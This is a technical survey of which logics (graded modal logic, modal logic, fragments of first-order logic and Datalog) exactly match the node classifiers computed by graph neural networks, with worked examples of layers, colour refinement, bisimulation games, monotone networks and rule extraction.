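# First-order logic fragments that capture graph neural network classifiers, and the role of active-domain quantification

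## Graph neural networks as yes/no classifiers, and what it means for a logic to capture them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Engineers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, recommend products and improve traffic navigation. A GNN starts with a vector of numbers at each node and recomputes these vectors in a fixed number of steps, called layers. In each layer, a node's new vector depends on its old vector and those of its neighbours. If a final step turns each node's vector into a yes or a no, the GNN defines a property of nodes.

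Logical formulas also define properties of nodes. For example, "x is red and has a blue neighbour" is true at some nodes of a coloured graph and false at others. We can therefore ask which formulas define the same properties as the networks of a given design. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) answered a version of this question for a basic design in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*. They asked it for practical as well as conceptual reasons. Once each of two designs matches a logic, everything logicians know about how the two logics compare also applies to the networks.

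### One layer, worked by hand

A finite labelled graph G = (V, E, λ) consists of a finite set V of nodes, a set E of edges, and a function λ that gives each node a vector of zeros and ones, with one position per label. Edges have no direction and never join a node to itself. A pointed graph (G, v) is a graph G with one node v singled out. A node classifier, or node query, maps each pointed graph to true or false and assigns the same value to isomorphic pointed graphs, meaning those that differ only in the names of their nodes.

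One layer replaces λ by a new function λ′:

λ′(v) = COM( λ(v), AGG( {{ λ(u) : u ∈ N(v) }} ) )

Here N(v) is the set of neighbours of v, and the double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeated elements. The aggregation function AGG maps a multiset of vectors to one vector, and COM is the combination function. Every node uses the same AGG and COM, and neither function depends on node names, so isomorphic graphs get the same results. An AC (aggregate-combine) network applies several layers in turn, then a classification function that maps each node's final vector to true or false. In an ACR network, each layer also has a readout, a function of the multiset of all nodes' vectors, and COM takes its value as a third argument.

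As Kostylev points out in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks (A Logician's View)*, nothing in this definition is "neural" yet, because AGG and COM may be any functions. In practice, AGG is usually a sum, maximum or average, taken position by position, and COM(x, y) has the form σ(xC + yA + b). Training determines the matrices C and A and the vector b, while σ is a fixed non-linear function. Two common choices of σ are ReLU, which maps x to max(0, x), and truncated ReLU, which also caps the result at 1, giving min(max(0, x), 1).

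Take a graph with nodes a, b, c, d and edges ab, ac and cd, where a and d are red and b and c are blue. Let AGG be the sum, and let COM keep the two label positions and write σ(s − 1) into a third. Here σ is truncated ReLU, and s is the number of blue neighbours, which is the second position of the sum.

| Node | Label (red, blue) | Neighbours | Sum of their labels | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
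| a | (1, 0) | b, c | (0, 2) | (1, 0, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | a | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| c | (0, 1) | a, d | (2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| d | (1, 0) | c | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

If the classification function accepts a node when the third position of its vector is 1, the network accepts only a. On any finite graph, it accepts exactly the nodes with at least two blue neighbours. With the maximum or the average instead of the sum, a and d, which have the same label, would also have the same aggregate (0, 1), so no combination function could give them different vectors.

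### Formulas with one free variable

First-order formulas about such graphs start from the atoms E(x, y) ("an edge joins x and y"), x = y, and one atom per label, such as Red(x). The connectives "not", "and" and "or" and the quantifiers ∃ and ∀ build larger formulas. A formula with exactly one free variable, one that no quantifier binds, is a node classifier. An example from Barceló and colleagues is

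Red(x) ∧ ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y)) ∧ ∃z (E(x, z) ∧ Green(z)),

which is true at the red nodes that have both a blue and a green neighbour. One writes (G, v) ⊨ φ when φ is true at v in G. The quantifiers range over the nodes of G and nothing else. That convention becomes a real choice once the nodes carry real numbers as identifiers, the kind of input that *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) studies: "there is a y" could then mean any real number, and restricting y to the reals that occur in the graph is active-domain quantification.

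An AC network with L layers uses no information from beyond distance L, so full first-order logic is far too generous a match for it. Modal logics have the same kind of locality. Graded modal logic (GML) has the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ◇≥k φ

where p is a label and k a positive whole number. A formula p is true at v if v carries the label p; ¬ and ∧ have their usual meaning; and ◇≥k φ is true at v if at least k neighbours of v satisfy φ. Basic modal logic (ML) allows only k = 1, written ◇φ. The depth of a formula is the largest number of ◇ operators nested inside one another. Modal logicians normally evaluate these formulas on directed graphs; *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) follows the usual practice for GNNs and treats an undirected edge as running both ways.

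GML has no variables, but it is a fragment of first-order logic all the same. Take ◇◇≥2 Blue, "some neighbour has at least two blue neighbours". Each modal operator becomes a quantifier with an edge atom attached:

∃y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x)))

The inner quantifier uses the variable x a second time, which is legitimate because the formula has no further need of the original x at that point. To get rid of the counting quantifier ∃≥2, one spells it out with two variables and an inequality:

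∃y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃z ∃w (z ≠ w ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(y, w) ∧ Blue(z) ∧ Blue(w)))

In the four-node graph this is true at b and c, the two neighbours of a. Expressing counts without counting quantifiers takes more variables. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives the example "every node has at least d neighbours", which needs two variables with counting quantifiers and at least d + 1 without them.

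The logic C2 keeps the two variables and the counting quantifiers and drops the requirement that an edge atom accompany every quantifier. Barceló and colleagues use the C2 formula

Red(x) ∧ ∃y (¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x))),

In the small graph, d satisfies "x is red, and some node not adjacent to x has at least two blue neighbours" because of a. No AC network computes this property on all graphs, since the node with the two blue neighbours may be arbitrarily far from x or in a separate component. GML with global counting lies between GML and C2, and adds to GML an operator for "at least k nodes of the whole graph satisfy φ". It is still weaker than C2. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2026), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, mention "x has exactly k non-neighbours" as a property that the networks matching GML with global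 counting cannot express.

### Colour refinement, bisimulation and unravelling

Colour refinement is a procedure for comparing graphs. Much of the GNN literature identifies it with the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test. Every node starts with its label as its colour. In each round, its new colour is the pair of its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. The four-node graph starts with two colours and has four after one round, because a is red with two blue neighbours, d is red with one blue neighbour, c is blue with two red neighbours, and b is blue with one red neighbour.

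The procedure has the same structure as an AC network, which limits the nodes that such networks can distinguish. If two nodes have the same colour after L rounds, every AC network with L layers gives them the same vector. The proof is by induction, starting from the labels as the initial vectors. If two nodes have the same colour after t + 1 rounds, then after t rounds they had the same colour and the same multiset of neighbours' colours. By induction, the same holds for their vectors after t layers, so AGG and COM receive identical arguments and produce the same new vector for both nodes, whatever functions they are.

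For example, an AC network cannot distinguish the nodes of an unlabelled six-node cycle from those of two separate unlabelled triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours and starts with the same colour, so the colours stay equal in every round. Hence no AC network computes "x lies on a triangle", although a first-order formula with three variables defines it. Adding a readout does not help, because both graphs have six nodes and so the multisets of colours over all nodes are also equal.

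Grohe proves that two nodes have the same colour after t rounds exactly when they satisfy the same GML formulas of depth at most t. Barceló and colleagues cite a classical result with C2 in place of GML, which is consistent with Grohe's because it concerns two nodes of the same graph. The C2 version can fail for nodes of different graphs. For example, a node on a triangle and a node on a cycle of four have the same colour in every round, but the C2 sentence "there are at least four nodes" is true only in the cycle of four.

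Bisimulation is the corresponding notion for ML. A bisimulation between two graphs (or a graph and itself) is a set Z of pairs of nodes such that, for each pair (v, w) in Z,

- v and w carry the same labels;
- for every neighbour u of v, some neighbour u′ of w has (u, u′) in Z;
- for every neighbour u′ of w, some neighbour u of v has (u, u′) in Z.

In a graded bisimulation, Z must also match the neighbours of v one to one with those of w. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) traces this notion to de Rijke in 2000. In the four-node graph, each red node has at least one neighbour, all of them blue, and each blue node has at least one neighbour, all of them red. Pairing every red node with every red node and every blue node with every blue node therefore gives a bisimulation. Hence no ML formula separates a from d, but the GML formula ◇≥2 Blue does.

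Cuenca Grau and colleagues use a game version that tracks both depth and counting. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, start with a pebble on each of the two nodes. In each round, Spoiler picks one of the pebbles and a non-empty set of at most c neighbours of its node, and Duplicator must pick the same number of neighbours of the other node. Spoiler then chooses one node from Duplicator's set, Duplicator chooses one from Spoiler's, and the pebbles move to those nodes. Duplicator loses if she cannot find a large enough set or if the pebbles stand on nodes with different labels. She can avoid losing for ℓ rounds exactly when the two starting nodes satisfy the same GML formulas of depth at most ℓ in which no count exceeds c. If the game starts from a and d with a bound of 2, Spoiler picks the nodes b and c and wins immediately, because d has only one neighbour. With a bound of 1, he never wins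 from these nodes.

The L-unravelling of (G, v) is a tree with one node for every walk of length at most L that starts at v, and each tree node carries the label of the node where its walk ends. Walks may turn back, so the unravelling of a to depth 2 has the root a, two blue children for the walks to b and c, and below them three red leaves for the walks a–b–a, a–c–a and a–c–d. In the 6-cycle and in the triangle, every node unravels into the same binary tree. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, use the fact that a GML formula of depth L has the same truth value at v and at the root of its L-unravelling, with tree edges read from parent to child. An AC network with L layers likewise gives v and the root the same final vector.

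### Why it matters that the graphs are finite

Much of classical model theory rests on the compactness theorem: if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then so is the whole set. The theorem fails if only finite graphs are allowed as structures. For example, take the set that contains the sentence "there are at least n nodes" for every n. Each finite subset is true in a large enough finite graph, but only an infinite graph satisfies the whole set.

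Theorems whose proofs use compactness may therefore fail on finite graphs, and some do. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau give as examples the Łoś–Tarski theorem, which links preservation under embeddings to existential formulas, and Lyndon's theorem on positive formulas. Van Benthem's theorem, which matters most for GNNs, also holds on finite graphs. It states that a first-order property of nodes is invariant under bisimulation exactly when an ML formula defines it. Rosen later proved the finite version, and Otto proved the finite version for graded bisimulation and GML. These results do not follow directly from the unrestricted ones, because a formula may be invariant under bisimulation on all finite graphs but not on all infinite ones.

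### Separating nodes, and computing a property on all graphs

The literature uses "expressive power" for several different things, which Kostylev's notes treat separately. One is distinguishing power. A class of networks can distinguish two pointed graphs if some network in the class gives them different answers, and this network may differ from pair to pair. Two groups independently found in 2019 that AC networks can distinguish two pointed graphs exactly when colour refinement separates the two nodes.

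Uniform expressiveness requires one fixed network to give the right answer at every node of every finite graph. Non-uniform expressiveness is weaker because it allows a different network for each n. That network has to be right only on graphs with at most n nodes, and its size may grow with n.

Reachability illustrates all three. Let the property be "some path leads from x to a red node". Colour refinement separates every node with this property from every node without it. On graphs with at most n nodes, a network with n − 1 layers can compute the property by starting with the red nodes marked and, in each layer, also marking every neighbour of a marked node. But no AC network computes it on all graphs. For a network with L layers, take a path with L + 1 edges and no red nodes, and let x be one end. Colouring the other end red changes the correct answer at x but doesn't change the L-unravelling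 of x, so the network's output at x stays the same.

Without limits on network size, the non-uniform notion can be very permissive. Kostylev cites a theorem of Loukas that AC networks compute, non-uniformly, every node classifier on connected graphs whose nodes all have different labels. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2024) considers families with one network per graph size, where the number of layers is bounded and the total weight grows at most polynomially. These families compute exactly the queries of a local fragment of FO+C, first-order logic with terms that count nodes and do arithmetic on the counts, when the fragment can also use arbitrary fixed relations on the whole numbers. Without those extra relations, the same fragment can still express every query computed by a single network with rational weights and piecewise linear activation functions. Uniform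 expressiveness is the natural notion for comparing a network with a formula, since a formula is also one fixed object that applies to graphs of every size.

### Three claims that go by the name of capture

Barceló and colleagues define a network as capturing a formula if the two agree at every node of every graph. In Grohe's 2021 paper, the network may output a real number, as long as it is within some fixed ε < 1/2 of the correct 0 or 1. One can make at least three different claims about how a class of networks relates to a whole logic.

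The weakest claim is that every formula has an equivalent network. This is true for GML and AC networks with sum aggregation, and the layer computed above is an example for the formula ◇≥2 Blue. The claim leaves open what else the networks compute. A sum network can also accept the nodes with more red than blue neighbours, by applying truncated ReLU to the difference of the two counts. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* notes that no first-order formula defines this property, so no GML formula does either. A larger logic can still bound the networks from above. Grohe's results show that the properties computed by single networks with rational weights and piecewise linear activations lie strictly between GML and the local fragment of FO+C.

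Capture within first-order logic compares a logic with a class of networks only on classifiers that some first-order formula defines. The standard example is the theorem on sum aggregation by Barceló and colleagues: a first-order formula has an equivalent AC network if and only if it has an equivalent GML formula. "More red than blue neighbours" is not a counterexample, because no first-order formula defines it.

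A logic exactly captures a class of networks if its formulas and the networks define the same classifiers, with no proviso. None of the logics above can do this for AC networks in general. Because the definition allows arbitrary functions, for any set S of whole numbers there is a one-layer AC network that counts a node's neighbours and accepts if the number belongs to S. There are uncountably many such sets but only countably many formulas in any of these logics. Kostylev reports a result of Pflueger and colleagues that unrestricted AC networks compute exactly the classifiers that are invariant under graded bisimulation up to some fixed depth, including some that no computer program can evaluate. Exact capture therefore requires restricting the functions in the layers. One restriction that works is to aggregate by taking the maximum, and Lutz states in *The Logical Expressive Power of Graph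 Neural Networks* that such networks compute exactly the classifiers of ML.

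## Networks that take maxima or count up to a cap

Taking the maximum discards how many times a vector occurs among a node's neighbours. A weaker restriction keeps this count up to a fixed cap. Cuenca Grau and colleagues show that GML exactly captures the networks under this weaker restriction, as ML does for those that take the maximum.

For a multiset M and a positive whole number k, let M_k be the multiset obtained by cutting every multiplicity above k down to k. An aggregation function AGG is k-bounded if AGG(M) = AGG(M_k) for every M. It is bounded if it is k-bounded for some k, and set-based if it is 1-bounded. The maximum is set-based. An example for larger k is max-k-sum, which adds up the k largest entries in each position. Take the multiset M = {{(3, 2), (2, 4), (2, 4)}}:

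| Aggregation | Value on M | Value with a third copy of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Max-2-sum | (3 + 2, 4 + 4) = (5, 8) | (5, 8) |
| Sum | (7, 10) | (9, 14) |
| Average | (7/3, 10/3) | (9/4, 7/2) |

The cap applies to each vector separately. A 1-bounded function may still depend on a thousand neighbours if they all have different vectors.

By the theorem, AC networks with bounded aggregation compute exactly the node classifiers of GML, and AC networks with set-based aggregation compute exactly those of ML. The combination and classification functions can be arbitrary.

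### From a formula to a network

Let φ be a GML formula with subformulas φ₁, …, φ_L, ordered so that each comes after its own subformulas, so φ_L is φ itself. The network gives every node a vector with L positions. Position i should end up as 1 if φ_i is true at the node and 0 otherwise.

An initial layer copies the labels into the positions of the atomic subformulas and puts 0 everywhere else. L identical layers follow. They aggregate with max-n-sum, where n is the largest count in φ, and use the usual combination function with truncated ReLU as σ. If x is the node's own vector and y the aggregate, suitable weights give these updates:

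| Subformula φ_i | New value of position i |
|---|---|
| a label | x_i |
| ¬φ_j | σ(1 − x_j) |
| φ_j ∧ φ_k | σ(x_j + x_k − 1) |
| ◇≥c φ_j | σ(y_j − c + 1) |

To check the last row, suppose that position j is correct at every node and that m neighbours satisfy φ_j. Then y_j = min(n, m). Since c is at most n, the number y_j − c + 1 is at least 1 if m ≥ c and at most 0 if m < c, so truncated ReLU returns the right truth value. The other rows are immediate. By induction, position i is correct after layer i and stays correct, and the network accepts a node if the last position is 1. If φ is an ML formula, then n = 1 and max-1-sum is the maximum.

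Barceló and colleagues gave the same construction with an ordinary sum. The cap doesn't change the result because no count in φ exceeds n.

Cuenca Grau and colleagues give the example ◇≥3 p ∧ ¬◇≥3 q. Let v be an unlabelled node with three neighbours, each labelled with both p and q. The formula is false at v, and v's vector changes as follows.

| | p | q | ◇≥3 p | ◇≥3 q | ¬◇≥3 q | whole formula |
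|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initially | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last position is wrong after layer 2, because layer 2 computed it from the outdated value 1 for ¬◇≥3 q. The network therefore needs enough layers for corrections to pass up through the formula. Three layers would be enough here, though the general proof uses six.

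### Finitely many vectors

The translation from networks to formulas works because a bounded network produces only finitely many different vectors, even over all finite graphs together. Let S_ℓ be the set of vectors that can occur after ℓ layers. With d labels, S₀ has 2^d elements. If S_ℓ is finite, a node's next vector depends on its current vector, for which there are |S_ℓ| possibilities, and on the capped multiplicity of each element of S_ℓ among its neighbours. Each of those multiplicities is a number from 0 to k. Hence

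|S_(ℓ+1)| ≤ |S_ℓ| · (k + 1)^|S_ℓ|.

With a single label the bound grows like this:

| | Initially | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2 | 2 · 2² = 8 | 8 · 2⁸ = 2,048 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 2 · 3² = 18 | 18 · 3¹⁸ = 6,973,568,802 |

A third layer with k = 1 takes the bound to a number with 620 digits.

The bound is larger than necessary for undirected graphs, because v is a neighbour of each of its neighbours, which rules out many combinations. With k = 1 and two layers, each neighbour of v has one of two labels and either has or doesn't have a neighbour whose label differs from v's, so there are four kinds of neighbour. The final vector of v depends only on its label and on which of the four kinds occur, so there are at most 2 · 2⁴ = 32 possibilities. For k = 2 the same count gives 2 · 3¹² = 1,062,882, which is far below seven billion but still large for two layers and two possible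 labels.

With an unbounded sum, even a single layer that counts red neighbours can output infinitely many values. The argument would also fail for the maximum if keys were real-valued, because there would be infinitely many initial vectors.

### From a network to a formula

Because S_ℓ is finite, one could write a formula for each vector that can occur, layer by layer. Cuenca Grau and colleagues instead use the game between Spoiler and Duplicator, and they take the same approach for larger logics when they add bounded readouts or aggregation over non-neighbours.

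They first show that the game limits what the network can distinguish. Suppose that Duplicator can survive ℓ rounds from the nodes v₁ and v₂ when Spoiler may pick at most k neighbours at a time. Then every network with k-bounded aggregation gives v₁ and v₂ the same vector after ℓ layers.

The proof is by induction on ℓ. For ℓ = 0, the two nodes have the same labels. For ℓ > 0, suppose Duplicator can survive ℓ rounds. Then she can also survive ℓ − 1 rounds, so by the induction hypothesis v₁ and v₂ have the same vector after ℓ − 1 layers. If the capped multisets of their neighbours' vectors differ, then some vector s occurs, say, k₁ times around v₁ and k₂ times around v₂, with k₂ < k₁ and k₂ < k. Spoiler picks min(k, k₁) neighbours of v₁ that have the vector s. Duplicator must pick equally many neighbours of v₂, and at least one of them, u, has a different vector. Spoiler chooses u, and Duplicator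 can only answer with a node whose vector is s. By the induction hypothesis, she can't survive the remaining ℓ − 1 rounds from two nodes with different vectors. This contradicts the assumption, so the capped multisets agree. The aggregates are therefore equal, and so are the new vectors.

The next ingredient is a formula that describes a node as precisely as the game allows. Fix the cap c, and call two nodes n-equivalent if Duplicator can survive n rounds from them. The characteristic formula χ⁰_v lists the labels that v has and negates those that it lacks. The formula χⁿ⁺¹_v is the conjunction of

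- χ⁰_v;
- ◇≥m χⁿ_w, for each neighbour w of v and each m ≤ c such that at least m neighbours of v are n-equivalent to w;
- ¬◇≥m χⁿ_w, for each neighbour w of v and every other m from 1 to c;
- ¬◇ ⋀_w ¬χⁿ_w, where w runs over the neighbours of v.

A node u satisfies χⁿ_v exactly when it is n-equivalent to v. The last conjunct excludes neighbours of a kind that v doesn't have. Otto's earlier version of the formula, from 2019, lacked this conjunct, and Cuenca Grau and colleagues point out that the theorem fails without it. If v is isolated, there are no neighbours w, so the second and third conjuncts contribute nothing, and without the last one the formula would be true at every node with the same labels as v. The last conjunct becomes ¬◇(true), "there are no neighbours", because the empty conjunction inside it counts as true.

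For a fixed number d of labels, a fixed depth and a fixed cap, there are only finitely many characteristic formulas up to equivalence. At depth 0 there are 2^d. At depth n + 1, a node's labels and the number of its neighbours that satisfy each depth-n characteristic formula, counted up to the cap, determine its formula.

For a network with L layers and k-bounded aggregation, let φ be the disjunction of the formulas χᴸ_v, with cap k, over all pointed graphs (G, v) that the network accepts. φ is finite once repeated disjuncts are dropped. Every accepted node satisfies its own disjunct. Conversely, if a node u satisfies χᴸ_v for an accepted v, the two nodes are L-equivalent, so the network gives them the same final vector and also accepts u. So φ and the network define the same classifier. The formula has depth at most L and no count above k, and for set-based aggregation it is an ML formula.

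Combining the two translations gives a normal form. Every bounded AC network, whatever its combination functions, has an equivalent one with max-n-sum, truncated ReLU and whole-number weights, though the new network may have far more layers. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to produce readable formulas, and Cuenca Grau and colleagues leave practical extraction and tight bounds on formula size to future work.

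### The formula of a small network

One example is a network with one label, Red, and one layer. It aggregates with max-2-sum, sets COM(x, y) = y − x, and accepts a node if the result is at least 1.

| | No red neighbour | One red neighbour | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node not red | 0 | 1 (accept) | 2 (accept) |
| Node red | −1 | 0 | 1 (accept) |

Only four values occur, although the general bound allows 18. There are, however, 18 characteristic formulas of depth 1 with cap 2, one for each combination of the node's label, the capped number of red neighbours and the capped number of other neighbours. The network accepts nine of these combinations. One of the nine formulas is

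¬Red ∧ ◇Red ∧ ¬◇≥2 Red ∧ ¬◇¬Red,

which describes a node that is not red and whose only neighbour is red. The number of non-red neighbours makes no difference to the network, so the disjunction of all nine simplifies to

(¬Red ∧ ◇Red) ∨ (Red ∧ ◇≥2 Red).

### Monotone networks

The network in this example accepts a node that isn't red and has exactly one red neighbour, but stops accepting it once the node itself becomes red. This can't happen in a monotone network. For two multisets of vectors, write M ≤ M′ if each element of M can be matched with an element of M′ that is at least as large in every position, using a different element of M′ for each. A network is monotone if larger inputs never give smaller outputs in any of its aggregation and combination functions, and if it accepts a node when the final value reaches a fixed threshold. Sum and maximum are monotone aggregation functions on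 vectors without negative entries. The average is not, because an additional neighbour with small entries can lower it.

These networks match fragments of GML with little or no negation. Formulas in the existential-positive fragment use only labels, ∧, ∨ and ◇≥k. The existential fragment also allows ¬ directly in front of a label.

| Monotone network | Matching logic |
|---|---|
| Any non-decreasing aggregation | existential-positive GML |
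| Maximum only | existential-positive ML |
| Any non-decreasing aggregation, after a recoding layer | existential GML |
| Maximum only, after a recoding layer | existential ML |

A recoding layer transforms each node's label vector independently of the node's neighbours, for instance by adding a position for "not red". Wałęga and Cuenca Grau proved the first two matches for networks with non-negative weights. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* covers arbitrary non-decreasing functions and adds the recoding layer.

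The monotone networks in the first row have no cap. They can use an ordinary sum, which has infinitely many possible values, and still compute only GML classifiers. No monotone network computes "more red than blue neighbours", because adding a blue neighbour can change the output from yes to no. The fragments also cannot express "exactly k red neighbours" or "an even number of neighbours".

### Why finitely many trees suffice

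The proof starts from homomorphisms between graphs. A homomorphism from (G, v) to (H, w) is a function h from the nodes of G to the nodes of H that maps v to w and edges to edges. For every node u of G, h(u) must also have all the labels of u. A homomorphism is injective if it maps distinct nodes to distinct nodes.

If h is an injective homomorphism from G to H with h(v) = w, then any monotone network that accepts (G, v) also accepts (H, w). By induction on the layers, the vector of h(u) is at least as large as that of u for every node u of G. This holds for the initial labels. In each layer, h maps the neighbours of u to distinct neighbours of h(u) whose vectors are at least as large, so the aggregate and the new vector are at least as large too.

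When a network takes a maximum, h need not be injective, since merging two neighbours doesn't lower the maximum. Merging can change the answer when the network takes a sum. Suppose that a network adds a node's own value to those of its neighbours and accepts the node if the total is at least 3. If v has two neighbours and all three nodes carry the value 1, the network accepts v. After the two neighbours merge, the total is 2 and the network rejects v.

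A preservation theorem translates this kind of behaviour into a restriction on formulas. It applies to classes of pointed graphs that are invariant under L-unravelling, meaning that a pointed graph belongs to the class exactly when its L-unravelling does. Such a class is preserved under injective homomorphisms if and only if an existential-positive GML formula of depth at most L defines it. The same holds for arbitrary homomorphisms, with ML in place of GML. The theorem covers networks with L layers because they satisfy the invariance condition.

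To find the formula, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau look for the smallest trees in the class. A well-quasi-order is an ordering in which every infinite sequence a₁, a₂, … contains some a_i ≤ a_j with i < j, so every set has only finitely many minimal elements, up to equivalence. Trees of height at most L, ordered by whether one embeds in the other, form a well-quasi-order. For height 0 there are only 2^d trees. A taller tree consists of a root label and a finite list of shorter trees, and Higman's lemma states that finite lists over a well-quasi-order again form one. The argument needs the bound on height, which comes from the number of layers, because without it there are infinite families of trees none of which maps injectively into another.

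Finitely many minimal trees T₁, …, T_r therefore determine the class. A node belongs to it exactly when some T_i maps injectively into the node's unravelling, root to root. The remaining step is to express by a formula that a tree T maps into the unravelling in this way.

The formula in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* groups equivalent children of the root of T and requires enough neighbours for each group. As printed, it is too weak, because a single neighbour can count for two groups. If the root has one red child and one child that is both red and blue, the formula is ◇Red ∧ ◇(Red ∧ Blue). A node whose only neighbour is red and blue satisfies it, but the two children can't map injectively to one neighbour.

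Hall's marriage theorem supplies a repair. Let the root of T have children t₁, …, t_m, and let ψ_i be the formula for the subtree at t_i. One can assign a different suitable neighbour to every child exactly when, for each set J of children, at least |J| neighbours are suitable for some child in J. The conjunction of the root's labels with

⋀_J ◇≥|J| ⋁_(i ∈ J) ψ_i,

over all non-empty sets J, therefore does the job. In the example it adds the missing requirement ◇≥2 Red. The corrected formula contains no negation, so the theorem stands. For homomorphisms that may merge nodes, ◇ψ_i for each child is enough.

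Conversely, the earlier construction turns an existential-positive formula into a monotone network if we omit the row for negation, the only one with a negative weight, and compute φ_j ∨ φ_k as σ(x_j + x_k). Every monotone network therefore has an equivalent one with non-negative weights, so requiring such weights, a common way to enforce monotonicity, does not reduce expressive power.

### Reading Datalog rules off a trained network

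Existential-positive formulas can be read as if-then rules, which can explain a model's predictions. Datalog is a database language made of such rules. For example, E(x, y) ∧ Red(y) → Flag(x) adds the label Flag to every x that has an edge to a red y. *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2026) translates a family of monotone networks into Datalog programs whose rules are applied once, instead of repeatedly until nothing new follows. The graphs have directed edges, possibly of several colours, and a node aggregates separately over each colour.

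Monotonic max-sum networks have non-negative weights, use either max-k-sum or an ordinary sum in each layer, and apply a threshold at the end. Their activation function must be non-decreasing, non-negative and unbounded. ReLU meets these conditions, but truncated ReLU doesn't because it is bounded.

The translation first replaces every sum by a capped sum. A layer may produce infinitely many values, but only finitely many of them lie below any given number, so there is a smallest positive value ε that a neighbour can contribute. Once enough neighbours contribute at least ε each, further ones can't change the final answer. For the last layer, a sufficient cap is

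⌈(β − b) / (w · ε)⌉,

or 0 if this is negative. Here w is the smallest positive weight, b the smallest bias, and β the least whole number at which the activation function reaches the threshold. Earlier layers use the same expression with a threshold computed from the layer above.

For example, suppose a one-layer ReLU network counts a node's red neighbours, multiplies the count by 0.5, subtracts 1 and accepts if the result is at least 1. Then ε = 1, w = 0.5, b = −1 and β = 1, so the cap is 2/0.5 = 4. The network accepts exactly the nodes with at least four red neighbours. The body of the matching rule uses four variables y₁, …, y₄, with the atoms E(x, y_i) and Red(y_i) for each i and the inequality y_i ≠ y_j for each pair i < j.

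In every rule of the translation, the variables form a tree with x at the root, and inequalities occur only between variables with the same parent. If the network uses only the maximum, the rules need no inequalities. Conversely, every program of tree-shaped rules without inequalities has an equivalent max network. For networks with sums, Tena Cucala and colleagues leave open whether a smaller class of rules would be enough.

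Finding the rules requires a way to test whether a rule is sound, meaning that on every graph the network derives everything the rule derives. Because the network is monotonic, testing a few small graphs is enough. One replaces the variables in the rule's body with constants, runs the network on the resulting graph, and checks whether it derives the head. A max network needs only one run, with a different constant for each variable. For a network with sums, one must also test every case the rule's inequalities allow in which several variables share a constant.

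In principle, one can list all tree-shaped rules up to the size that the caps allow and keep the sound ones. The number of candidates is doubly exponential in the number of layers, and the paper describes the method as mainly of theoretical interest for networks with sums. For max networks, it reduces the search by ignoring atoms that are multiplied only by zero weights and by skipping rules that a more general sound rule already covers. In a one-layer example with three labels, ignoring those atoms reduces the candidates for one of the heads from 5,832 to 2 · 3 · 3 = 18 (the paper misprints the product as 12).

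It is cheaper to explain one prediction at a time. The algorithm of Tena Cucala and colleagues works backwards from the predicted label and collects the neighbours that contributed through non-zero weights. Their example has two layers with sum aggregation and ReLU, and nodes a and b that carry the label U₁. Node a has edges to b and to an unlabelled node e. If u is 1 or 0 according to whether a node carries U₁, and s is the number of its neighbours that do, the first layer computes the two values 0.1u + s and s. The second averages them, and the network predicts the label U₂ if the result is at least 0.5. At a the values are 1.1 and 1, the result is 1.05, and the algorithm returns the rule

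U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x).

The atom U₁(x) is redundant here because it contributes only 0.05 to the result, and the network still reaches 1 without it. A second algorithm removes redundant atoms from a rule by adding atoms back in order of estimated importance, stopping once the rule is sound. Here it leaves E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x). This shorter rule completely describes the network's predictions of U₂, since 0.05u + s is at least 0.5 exactly when s is at least 1.

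Tena Cucala and colleagues also trained monotonic max-sum networks on several benchmarks for knowledge graph completion, which predicts facts missing from a database of entities and relations. The networks matched or outperformed state-of-the-art methods. The rules extracted for individual predictions had at most a few dozen atoms in their bodies, and pruning reduced this to about four or fewer. For several of the trained models, the optimised search also produced an equivalent program, whose rules account for every prediction the model can make on any input.

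## Networks that sum over neighbours

Because an ordinary sum can take infinitely many values, listing the vectors that occur no longer gives a finite formula, and some sum networks compute properties that no first-order formula defines. By the theorem of Barceló and colleagues mentioned in the first section, GML still describes the first-order part of what they compute. The theorem has two halves:

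- Every GML formula has an equivalent AC network with sum aggregation.
- If an AC network and a first-order formula define the same property, then some GML formula defines it too.

The second half holds for all AC networks, whatever their aggregation and combination functions. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, an earlier workshop paper by Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, had proved only the first half and left the second open. The full proof relies on a theorem about finite graphs that Martin Otto circulated in 2019.

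### A network for one formula

The first half uses the construction from the previous section, with an ordinary sum in place of the capped one. Take the formula p ∧ ◇≥2 q, "p, and at least two q-neighbours". It has four subformulas, so each node gets a vector with four positions, for p, q, ◇≥2 q and the whole formula. If x is a node's own vector, y the sum of its neighbours' vectors and σ truncated ReLU, every layer computes

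(x₁, x₂, σ(y₂ − 1), σ(x₁ + x₃ − 1)).

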